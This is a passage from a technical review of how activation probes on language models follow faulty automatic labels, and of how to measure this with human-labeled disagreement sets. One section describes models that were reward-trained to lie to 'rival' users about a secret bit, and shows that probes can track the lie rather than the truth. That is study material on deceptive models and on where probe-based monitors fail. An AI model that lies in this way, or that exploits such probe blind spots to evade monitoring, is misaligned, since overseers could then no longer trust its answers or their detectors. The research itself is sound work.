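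Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and found that a student model's gain from training on a supervisor model's labels depends on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the student's knowledge complements the supervisor's. A probe and a labeler built on closely related models may therefore share blind spots.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) describes experiments that are closer to probing, because they trained only a final classification layer on frozen image models. The supervisors were trained on pictures in which the background usually matched the label. In one set of bird pictures, only 5% had a background that didn't match. Students improved on these supervisors when their own training pictures were equally unbalanced, but the improvement shrank as the pictures became more balanced,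 probably because the balanced sets contained more pictures of the kind the supervisor mislabeled. A researcher who adds comments about identity groups to a training set to make it fairer, and then labels them with a biased classifier, could make the probe worse in the same way. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the student on the items it was most confident about, which raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

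Language models can avoid learning a teacher's error in a way that probes cannot. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own answers and a teacher's probabilities guide its training. In one model family, the teacher's error spread to students that made the same error in at least 0.11% of their answers before training, but not to a student that never made it before training. A probe lacks this protection because it trains on every label it is given, including the wrong ones.

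One result seems to contradict the idea that random errors do less harm. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) prompted Llama models with labeled examples and found that model-generated labels worked substantially better than randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. The paper suggests that the generated labels fit the model's understanding of the task. However, prompting does not fit weights to the labels, and a prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set, so random errors have less chance to average out.

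### What shifts the outcome

**Capacity.** A more flexible probe can learn more of the patterns behind the labeler's errors, such as the difference between the 600 flagged comments and the 400 others. With few training examples, it can also memorize random errors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained unregularized probes on 100 pictures per concept, far fewer than the number of weights, and all 148 probes fitted their training labels perfectly. Memorizing random errors makes a probe less accurate in general but doesn't make it repeat the labeler's random errors on new items. A probe that fits its training labels perfectly would have an *s* of 0 on that data whatever kind of errors the labeler made, so the disagreement set must exclude the training data.

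A probe with too little capacity can also copy the labeler's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for fine-tuned models, so the final activations did not represent most of these tasks fully linearly. If a linear probe can recover toxicity only partly from the activations but can easily detect the mention of a group, it will rely more on the mention.

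**Regularization.** An L2 penalty shrinks some directions more than others. In ridge regression, which combines squared error with this penalty, a penalty of size λ multiplies the fit along a principal direction with variance *v* by

v / (v + λ).

With λ = 1, a direction with variance 4 keeps 80% of its fit, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. The penalty therefore helps if the labeler's cue lies in a low-variance direction and hostility in a high-variance one, and hurts if the reverse is true. Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that regularizing a student can compensate for a teacher that was regularized too little, and so remove errors the teacher made by overfitting. Stronger weight decay gave no significant improvement in the OpenAI experiments, although the OpenAI paper notes that it might matter more for students that fit the supervisor's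 labels easily.

**Number of labels.** More labels help average out random errors, but they also make the probe more likely to learn a systematic one. Suppose a probe gives all comments that name a group whichever label most of them have in its training data. In the first version of the example, a training set of 50 comments contains about five that name a group, and the chance that most of the five are labeled correctly is 32%. With 500 training comments, the number Wehner and Fritz used, about 50 name a group and the chance drops to 6%. With 5,000, it is practically zero.

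**Choice of layer.** Suppose that a probe can read both toxicity and group mentions from one layer of the language model, but only toxicity from another. The best probes on the two layers agree with the labeler on 96% and 94% of comments, so validation against the labeler's labels selects the first layer. Against correct labels, the probes score 90% and 100%, so validation selects the second. A random sample of 100 correctly labeled comments would be enough to choose the second layer. About ten of them would name a group, and the second probe would label all ten correctly while the first would get them all wrong.

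### Planting errors in data with known answers

Researchers can find out how their own training procedure responds to label errors by planting some:

1. Take items with known correct labels, such as simple factual statements generated from a reliable table.
2. Prepare three sets of training labels. Leave the first set correct, flip labels at random in the second, and flip the same number in the third according to a rule, such as marking 80% of the true statements that contain a number as false.
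3. Train a probe on each set, using the same procedure as for the real probe. Choose the layer and the penalty by agreement with the same kind of labels the probe was trained on.
4. Test all three probes on held-out items that the rule would mislabel, and compute *s* for each.

The rule acts as the labeler, so this disagreement set needs no annotators. The probe trained on correct labels shows how hard the items are. If *s* is 0.95 for that probe, 0.92 for the one trained on randomly flipped labels and 0.15 for the one trained on labels flipped by the rule, then random errors have little effect on the probe, but it learns predictable ones. Repeating the test with different shares of flipped labels shows how common an error must be before the probe learns it.

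Burns and colleagues ran a version of this check with logistic-regression probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. Their labelers were probes restricted to the first *k* numbers of each activation vector, so a student probe that used the whole vector could reproduce them exactly. The students were barely more accurate than their labelers and agreed with them much more often than the labelers were right. When the researchers instead took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the labelers' accuracy, the students were substantially more accurate than the labels they trained on. The researchers also added random flips to the output of a labeler restricted to 300 numbers. The student's accuracy was close to that of the labeler before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

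Random errors can also lower accuracy when data is limited. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reports an experiment that introduced errors into the 2,818 training examples of the classifier Laya. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while flipping 20% to the most easily confused alternative lowered it by 7.4. For logistic regression on word frequencies, the losses were 6.9 and 10.1 points. A 20% error rate is well below the point where wrong labels outnumber correct ones, so predictable errors can lower accuracy long before they become the majority.

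A planted rule is usually simpler than a real labeler's habits, and a probe that resists one rule may still copy a subtler pattern. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides more realistic label errors in TRIVIA+, a benchmark for detecting unsupported answers. The benchmark has carefully checked labels and four noisy sets. One noisy set contains a language-model judge's verdicts. The other three simulate 15% error, using one annotator's dissenting labels, dissenting labels drawn at random, or random flips. A researcher could train one probe on the judge's verdicts and another on correct labels with as many random flips as the judge made errors, then compare how often each probe agrees with the judge on held-out answers that the judge got wrong.

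## Which label have probes followed when two labels conflict?

In experiments where the correct answer conflicted with another label, some probes followed the correct answer and others followed the other label. The result depended on the layer, the training examples, and whether the language model had the correct answer.

### Models that make mistakes for "Bob"

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, assembled 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with the correct answers and a second list of answers from a rule that produces plausible mistakes. Under one rule, the most populous city in a region is its capital. Under another, a sum is true only if the first digit of the stated total is one too high, so "21 + 34 = 65" counts as true and "21 + 34 = 55" as false. They fine-tuned eight open language models on each set separately,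 which gave 96 models. Each learned to give the correct answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the rule's answer when it contained "Bob".

They then trained probes on Alice prompts only, where the labels match both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give. On Bob prompts these two answers differ, so testing the probes there shows which one they track.

Most of the probes stayed with the correct answer. The study scores them by how much of a gap they close:

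share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

All three AUROCs use the correct answers as labels. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice prompts. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.85. That method appends each possible answer to the question in turn and fits a logistic regression to the two activation vectors together. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice prompts, and tested on the hardest quarter, in Bob prompts. The floor was again 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

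These averages include questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. Mallen and colleagues also compared the probes on only the questions where the two disagree. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe completely matches Alice's answers, and 0 means that it completely matches Bob's. The probes trained on Alice's answers again followed her answers, even though the model was giving Bob's.

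The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, training probes on Bob's answers in Bob prompts and applying them to Alice prompts. This is closer to training on a faulty labeler, because Bob's rule produces regular mistakes. These probes did not track the model's output either, since they didn't simply switch to the correct answers when the model began to give them.

Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. Because the best-scoring layer might be a late one, the study uses the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reaches 0.90 on held-out Alice prompts, for example, the study uses the first layer at 0.88 or above (0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40). This method requires no examples from Bob prompts.

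The averages include two sets of questions, on capitals and on authors, where the fine-tuned models barely learned Bob's mistakes. On the capitals questions in the harder test, the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93. Dividing by the 0.04 gap between them gives meaningless figures, such as −1.03 for the method that did best overall.

The correct answer was also easy to find in these models. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.86 on hard questions, almost the same as in Alice prompts. Fine-tuning had changed the models only lightly, through small add-on weights, and had taught them both correct and wrong answers. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best method in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%. They also warn that a real model might never track the truth and only happen to match it on questions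 that people can check. In that case, there would be no trustworthy "Alice" examples to train on.

### Probes trained without labels

Two of the methods that Mallen and colleagues tested learn without labels. One, contrast-consistent search, takes a question with "yes" appended (x⁺) and the same question with "no" appended (x⁻) and looks for a probe *p* that minimizes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

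The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The researchers hoped that few features besides truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring both terms of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss to zero using any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Take a feature *h* that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is zero because the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero because one of them is always 0. A probe that bases its output on whether a question contains the word "banana" can therefore get the same loss as one that tracks truth.

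In a later test on film reviews, the researchers told the model that a character called Alice was an expert on the sentiment of reviews, and gave her a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of each one. The unsupervised probes separated positive reviews from negative ones when the prompts left out Alice's opinion, but predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment when the prompts included it. The result was similar when the researchers ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", and accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

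Contrast-consistent search rarely followed the output in the quirky models, but those probes had trained on easy Alice prompts, in which nothing competed with the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained the method on Alice and Bob prompts together, the share it recovered on hard Bob questions dropped from 54% to 15%. Without labels, the method seems to find whichever feature stands out most in its training data, so adding data in which a rival feature stands out lowers the share it recovers.

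### Perfect aliasing

Labels can't distinguish two candidates that agree on every training example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studied it with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next.

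If the flag is 1, the prescribed answer is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer therefore match on ally trials and differ on rival trials. A probe fitted on ally trials comes out the same whichever of the two is used as its label, so only rival trials can show which one it tracks.

The clearest result comes from Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu trained with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The two labels are always opposite on rival trials, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the true bit, so the 0.006 does not show that training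 had erased or hidden it.

The second probe was trained on about 700 examples, including rival trials with the correct labels, while the first was trained on about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Still, extra ally trials alone could not have distinguished the two labels, since they agree on all of those trials.

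A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit. The successful probe may be detecting a copy of the input, and in Gemma it already scored 1.000 by layer 4. To check this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. One gives the lengths of two queues and defines the bit by which is longer. On these prompts, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. At layer 40, probes fitted on ally trials alone scored 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. But these two models lied on only 55% and 64% of rival trials. Every attempt to use rewards to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed, so the most dramatic result has been shown only for a bit stated in the prompt.

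Aliasing doesn't always make a probe follow the prescribed answer. In two reward-trained models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe followed the prescribed answer under one set of training settings (0.056 for the truth) and the true bit under another (0.815). The result also depended on the layer, at least in the models whose layers the paper plots. There, the probes that followed the prescribed answer at the final layer ranked the true bit perfectly at earlier layers. This fits the pattern in the quirky models, where the probes that sometimes followed the output were at late layers.

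### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often want to compare a probe's score across prompts, or before and after training. They can fit a new probe for each condition or fit one probe and freeze it, and the two methods can give opposite answers.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts for the game, fitted a probe on ally trials from one prompt, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. This frozen probe's AUROC for the true bit on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes refitted on each prompt's own ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. On one prompt, both the refitted and frozen probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

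The frozen probe still reads the truth from the activations on that prompt, which rules out a reversal in how the model represents truth. The refitted probes alone seem to show such a reversal because refitting changed the probe. The refitted probes also scored very differently on two prompts where the model lied at almost the same rate: 0.998 where it lied 80.3% of the time, and 0.080 where it lied 80.5% of the time.

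A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu froze a probe fitted on both kinds of trial with the bit stated in the prompt, then applied it to trials where the model had to infer the bit. In one Gemma model, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two scores come from different subsets of trials and this model lied on only about a quarter of the rival trials. Researchers who measure a siding rate before and after fine-tuning a language model would do well to report it for both a frozen and a refitted probe. If the rate changes only for the refitted probe, the refitting may have caused the change.

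### Correct answers the model rejects

Lu set correctness against the model's own opinion. When a model answers a question, the answer is right or wrong, and the model can also be asked whether it believes the answer. Crossing the two gives four kinds of answer:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

If a model is reasonably good at judging its own answers, most of the answers it endorses are correct, so a probe trained to separate correct from incorrect answers could be tracking either correctness or the model's self-judgment. Cells B and C distinguish the two, because B contains correct answers the model rejects and C contains incorrect answers it endorses. A direction that follows correctness should score B above C, and one that follows self-judgment should do the reverse.

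The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model sees the question about its belief. Writing μ_A for the average activation in cell A, and so on, Lu defines three directions:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_meta is the average effect of endorsement with correctness held fixed, and W_truth is the average effect of correctness with endorsement held fixed. Their sum, W_mix, is the contrast between correct, endorsed answers and incorrect, rejected ones.

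The most telling test builds a truth probe in a standard way, by subtracting the average activation over all wrong answers from the average over all correct ones. This doesn't use self-judgment. Lu computed this direction for four models on mathematics problems and applied it to questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Scored against correctness, the same rankings have AUROCs from 0.433 down to 0.126.

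W_truth did no better. Its AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in all eight comparisons between subjects (0.167 to 0.441) and in 16 further tests on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The change of subject cannot fully explain these low scores, because W_truth also scored below 0.5 in seven of eight tests on held-out questions from the same subject. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, at 0.693.

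W_truth still carries some information about correctness. In an analysis of all four cells that compared answers to the same question, scores along W_truth were higher for correct answers when self-judgment was held fixed, with standardized coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23. The difference was larger between answers the model endorsed and those it did not when correctness was held fixed, with coefficients of 0.35 to 0.69. The two labels agree on most answers, but when they conflict, the scores follow self-judgment because its effect is larger.

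### How correctness labels can yield self-judgment

A simplified version of Lu's model of the activations shows two ways this can happen. Suppose that a correct answer adds a vector **u** to the activation and a wrong one subtracts it, and that an endorsed answer adds **v** and a rejected one subtracts it. If the model endorses a share r₁ of its correct answers and r₀ of its wrong ones, the average over correct answers minus the average over wrong ones is

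2**u** + 2(r₁ − r₀)**v**.

The direction therefore picks up self-judgment whenever the model endorses right answers more often than wrong ones. In Lu's sample of film questions, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its correct answers and 41% of its wrong ones, so r₁ − r₀ is 0.44. If **v** is much longer than **u**, that difference is enough for self-judgment to dominate the direction.

W_truth gives the four cells equal weight, which removes this correlation and leaves 2**u**. It can still fail if **u** and **v** point in similar directions. The average difference between cells B and C is 2**u** − 2**v**, and its score along W_truth is

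4(‖**u**‖² − **u**·**v**).

This is negative whenever **u**·**v** exceeds ‖**u**‖². Balancing the training data does not help in that case, because moving along the correctness direction also moves along the self-judgment direction. A probe with a more flexible fit might find a part of **u** that does not overlap with **v**. Lu tested only differences between averages, so the study doesn't show whether logistic regression trained on many conflicts would do better.

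### Selecting only confident judgments

This study used a narrow selection of answers. Lu sampled eight answers to each question and, where at least one was right and one wrong, took one of each. The model then gave the probability that each answer was correct, and Lu kept the pair only if both probabilities were at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. For OLMo-3-7B, 5,549 mathematics problems produced 1,584 pairs, of which Lu kept 362. For Llama-3.1-8B, 17,856 film questions produced 3,682 pairs, of which Lu kept 2,780.

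The first filter removes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. The second removes answers the model is unsure about. This makes self-judgment a clean label but probably also a strong signal, since a model's activations are likely to differ more between answers it is 95% and 5% sure of than between answers it is 60% and 40% sure of. Probes could follow self-judgment less closely on answers the model is unsure about. Lu varied the threshold and found that the main pattern held. Because of the filtering, the study also can't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, and so how much they would reduce a probe's accuracy on average.

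The correctness labels in this study come from answer keys, which are a kind of automatic labeler. For films, a program checks whether the listed actor's name appears in the answer. Some questions have more than one right actor, but these made up only 1.4% to 2.4% of the answers, too few to produce reversals of this size.

### Objects and their usual surroundings

The image experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether a probe tracks an object or the things that tend to appear with it, rather than which of two sets of labels it follows. A probe trained on another probe's false positives was nearly as accurate as the original, even though none of its positive training pictures contained the object. The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Probes for sinks and toilets, which share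 a setting, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the 0.62 may come from the training procedure, since both probes used the same pictures as negative examples.

The study proposes three measurements to supplement accuracy:

- **Hard accuracy** is accuracy on the test pictures with random backgrounds.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the outline of the object. A linear probe's output is a sum over positions in the picture, so each position's contribution is easy to compute.
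- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the probe reacts to a change that leaves the object in place, such as flipping the picture or adding noise. If **w** is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δ is the resulting change in the activations, the score is 1 minus the average of |**w**·Δ| / ‖Δ‖.

The researchers also trained probes to predict where in the picture the object is, using hand-drawn outlines, and tried a version of each probe that ignores position:

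| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, ignoring position | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The probes trained on outlines had lower ordinary accuracy than the other probes but higher accuracy on the hard pictures. Someone choosing by ordinary accuracy would therefore reject the probes that rely least on the background. No probe did well on the hard pictures, where guessing gives 0.5, so training on outlines reduced the reliance on the background but did not eliminate it.

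Of the three measurements, robustness does little to distinguish the probes in the table, because it is close to 1 for all of them, including those that depend heavily on backgrounds. With many thousands of dimensions, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change, so a random direction would also score close to 1. Hard accuracy is more useful and the easiest to apply to text. For example, a researcher could change a comment's subject while keeping the insult, or remove the insult while keeping the subject. The segmentation score requires someone to mark where the concept appears, which for toxicity might mean highlighting the offending words.

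Maps of the evidence also showed that probes for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Nobody had planned to test for this cue. Swapping backgrounds would reveal it, but testing only for roads and trees would miss it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the training labels gave the probe a reason to learn:

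| Study | Labels or features in conflict | What the training labels favored | What the probe followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Correct answer and model's output | Neither | Mostly the correct answer, at middle layers |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Sentiment of a review and a character's opinion | No labels | The character's opinion |
| Jayabahu | True bit and prescribed answer | Neither | Often the prescribed answer at the final layer |
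| Lu | Correctness and self-judgment | Correctness | Self-judgment |
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | Object and its surroundings | The object, but the two usually appear together | Largely the surroundings |

The choice of probe layer explains much of the contrast between the quirky models and the secret-bit game. In both, probes on earlier layers tended to track the truth, and they became less reliable near the end of the network, where the model prepares its output. Lu's result doesn't fit this explanation, because self-judgment dominated from the middle layers onward.

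A second difference is whether the language model had the correct answer. Fine-tuning taught the quirky models the correct answers, and the secret-bit game puts the answer in the prompt. In Lu's conflicts, the model has by definition confidently misjudged its own answer. Its activations may contain little information about correctness beyond what went into that judgment, and better labels can't help a probe recover information that the activations lack. The same limit would apply to a truth probe on obscure facts, and perhaps less to a toxicity probe, since the text of a comment usually contains what a reader needs to judge it.

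The third difference matters most for probes trained on automatic labels. In the quirky models and the secret-bit game, the two candidate labels agreed on every training example, so a probe could follow the truth and still fit its training labels. When a labeler makes systematic errors, a probe fits its training labels better by repeating those errors. Only the probes trained on Bob's answers were in a similar situation. The good results from the Alice probes therefore do not show that a probe can avoid learning a faulty labeler's errors.

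All the conflicts so far come from experimental design, answer keys, or the model's own judgment. None of these studies tests a conflict between human annotators and an external labeler, such as a toxicity classifier or an LLM judge.

### Studies that use both automatic and human labels

No published study appears to report how often a probe's predictions match human labels when those labels conflict with the classifier's. Three recent papers come close by training probes on automatic labels and also using human labels.

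*Grounding Probes* (2026) compares two training sets for a probe that detects unsupported statements. One was a large set of answers labeled automatically by how many words they shared with a reference answer, and the other was 15,090 answers labeled by humans. On a human-labeled test set, the probes trained on human labels had AUROCs 0.162 to 0.236 higher than those trained on automatic labels, despite having far fewer examples. But the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone, because the human-labeled training data also included the source documents, which the other set lacked, and came from the same collection as the test set.

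*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives enough numbers for a rough estimate of which label its probe followed. The paper studies whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer, and trains a probe on an LLM judge's verdicts. The probe matched the judge on 78.1% of held-out items. On 198 items labeled by one annotator, it matched the human label 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always choosing the most common label. The judge and the annotator agreed on 73.8% of the 107 items that had gone to the judge.

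The gap between a probe's two agreement figures is q(2s − 1), where q is the disputed share and s is the siding rate. A gap of −0.114 and a disputed share of 0.262 give a siding rate of 0.28, which would mean that the probe sided with the judge on nearly three quarters of the disputes. This estimate is only illustrative because the three percentages come from different sets of items. The human-labeled items also included a type of problem that was scarce in the probe's training data, and on that type the probe did six points worse than the constant answer. Poor transfer could explain much of the gap even if the probe did not copy the judge.

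*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) has nearly everything the test requires. Its probes predict whether a language model's reasoning will reach the right answer. GPT-4o mini labeled their training data, and paid master's students labeled the test data for one of the two language models. The students and GPT-4o mini agreed on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of the answers in three sets of mathematics problems. Scoring the probes on only the disputed answers would require no new annotation.

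## How is a disagreement set built, and what does it cost?

People must label an item before anyone knows whether it belongs in a disagreement set. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of items, annotators must label about 20 random items to find one disagreement, so most of the budget goes to items that never enter the set. Several shortcuts find disagreements faster, but some of them produce badly misleading results about the probe.

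### The procedure

A researcher would take these steps in order:

1. Write the definition of the concept, with instructions for borderline cases.
2. Freeze the probe, including its layer, weights and cutoff.
3. Draw a pool of items from the kind of text the probe will read in use, leaving out its training data.
4. Run the labeler on the pool and save its raw scores as well as its labels.
5. Select items from the pool with known probabilities, and have people label them without seeing the output of the labeler or the probe.
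6. Extract the items on which the human label and the labeler's label differ.
7. Run the probe on these items and compute its siding rate separately for the labeler's false positives and false negatives.
8. Report the counts, the rates and their confidence intervals.

The first step is to define the concept, because many apparent labeling mistakes are differences of definition. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude either found it unsupported or had "Insufficient Information" to decide. An annotator who doesn't count unverifiable dates as hallucinated would disagree with those labels even if nobody had made a factual mistake.

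The word annotators are asked about also affects the criteria they report using. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how they decide whether a comment is "toxic", "offensive" or "hateful", giving each worker one of the three words. About 60% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned insults, compared with 43% for "offensive".

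The definition of disagreement should also cover items that fit neither label. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language-model judge and human annotators disagreed on 112 of 900 model-written texts, or 12.4%. Of those disagreements, 35 involved a third option, "N/A". Counting "N/A" as non-hateful leaves 78 disagreements, or 8.7%. For medical tests with ambiguous results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting the ambiguous results first as positive and then as negative.

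Freezing the probe before looking at the human labels stops the researcher from choosing a cutoff that gives an attractive siding rate. The labeler needs freezing too. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labeled 540 model outputs by hand and revised its LLM judge's prompt to bring the judge's scores closer to those labels. It also labeled another 108 outputs and kept them out of the tuning. Only those 108 would suit a disagreement set, because the tuning was meant to remove disagreements from the other 540.

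Annotators should work blind because seeing a score could sway them. The same researchers hid the judge's first scores and the name of the model that wrote each output. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a second expert labeled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. Hiding why an item was selected also helps, since people who know they are reading suspected mistakes may look harder for them.

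### How many disagreements are enough?

For a siding rate *s* estimated from *n* randomly selected disagreements, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n).

The 95% confidence interval for s is widest at s = 0.5, where a margin of ±10 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96 disagreements. If people and the classifier disagree on 5% of items, a researcher would need about 1,920 random items to find that many on average, or 5,760 judgments if three people label each item. The actual number of disagreements would usually be between 77 and 115. If the researcher can identify a group of items with 25% disagreement, 384 items and 1,152 judgments would give the same margin for that group.

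These figures are for a single overall rate. Separate rates for false positives and false negatives need about 96 disagreements each, and one kind may be very rare. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with answers that people have marked correct or incorrect. Of the 87 disagreements, 83 were correct answers that GPT-5 mini marked incorrect, and only 4 were incorrect answers that it marked correct. At that rate, finding 96 of the second kind would take about 44,000 answers. The 1,853 answers exclude 147 that GPT-5 mini marked incorrect and a second automatic check marked correct, so the imbalance was probably even greater at first.

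The simple interval breaks down in small sets. If a probe matches the human label on none of four disagreements, the formula gives a margin of zero. The FDA's worked examples use the score interval instead:

[s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For none out of four, this runs from 0% to 49%. For 10 out of 96, it runs from 5.8% to 18.1%.

Both formulas treat items as independent, but items from the same conversation or answers to the same question are not. Fujikawa and Sato had five answers to each question, so they bootstrapped by question, repeatedly drawing random sets of questions with all their answers and recalculating the AUROC each time. The standard error was 0.007 to 0.016, compared with at most 0.006 when they only retrained the detector and kept the test questions fixed.

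### Where to look for disagreements

The cheapest way to build a disagreement set is to start with text that people have already labeled. The original HateBench texts come with human labels, and running the LLM judge on about 7,800 of them produced 1,066 disagreements without any new annotation. Fujikawa and Sato similarly used TruthfulQA because labeling enough of their own models' answers by hand was not feasible. But existing labels follow someone else's definition of the concept, and the texts may differ from those the probe will be used on.

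If no such text exists, the simplest approach is to have people label a random sample of the pool. This gives unbiased estimates of the classifier's error rate and the probe's accuracy, and the disagreements in the sample are typical of those in the pool.

A researcher can also use the labeler's scores to choose which items to oversample. Kumar and colleagues wanted many toxic comments and judged random sampling too expensive because most comments online are harmless. They first had people rate 80 comments from each tenth of the Perspective score range. The raters agreed with each other on 90% of comments that scored below 0.1, 65% of those between 0.5 and 0.6, and 80% of those above 0.9. The researchers then drew half of their final dataset from scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

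Raters judged comments that Perspective scored between 0.5 and 0.7 "not toxic" overall, so a labeler that used Perspective with a cutoff of 0.5 would often disagree with them. But raters also disagreed most with each other in this range, so many of the disputed comments would be ambiguous. Sampling only near the cutoff would also miss the labeler's confident mistakes, such as the score of 0.82 for the film festival announcement.

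Another option is to run a second labeler and annotate the items on which the two labelers differ. Suppose the first labeler is wrong on 5% of items, and the second differs from it on 4% and is right on half of those. Annotators would then find a mistake by the first labeler in every two items they check instead of every 20. But they would find only 40% of its mistakes, because those items make up 2% of the total and its mistakes make up 5%. The other 60% are mistakes that both labelers make, and a probe may well be more likely to copy those.

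This problem is worse if the two labelers work in similar ways. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies of a test based on PCR, a method of copying genetic material. Four of the studies used other PCR-based tests to settle disagreements between the new test and older laboratory methods. The review does not count these other tests as independent checks, because they would tend to favor the new test. They generally did favor it when it was positive and the older methods were negative, but they more often supported the older methods when it was negative and the older methods were positive. Checking an LLM judge with another model from the same family carries a similar risk.

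Finally, researchers can write cases for which they know the correct label. Obeso and colleagues had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages to include 904 factual errors. Their labeling pipeline caught 729 of them and missed the other 175 because it never picked out the altered words for checking. The probe's training treats unchecked words as not hallucinated, so the 175 missed errors are a ready-made set of false negatives. Researchers can't use them to estimate how often the pipeline misses errors in ordinary answers, though, and Obeso and colleagues warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than those in real answers.

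| Source of items | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human labels | All rates, for that dataset | Definition and texts may not fit |
| Random sample of the pool | All rates, for the pool | Few disagreements per item |
| Oversampling by labeler score | All rates, if every score range is sampled and the results are weighted | Near the cutoff, many items are ambiguous |
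| Items on which two labelers differ | Siding rate on mistakes the second labeler catches | Misses shared mistakes |
| Hand-written cases | Siding rate on the kinds of mistake written | No information about how common they are |

### Weighting the sample

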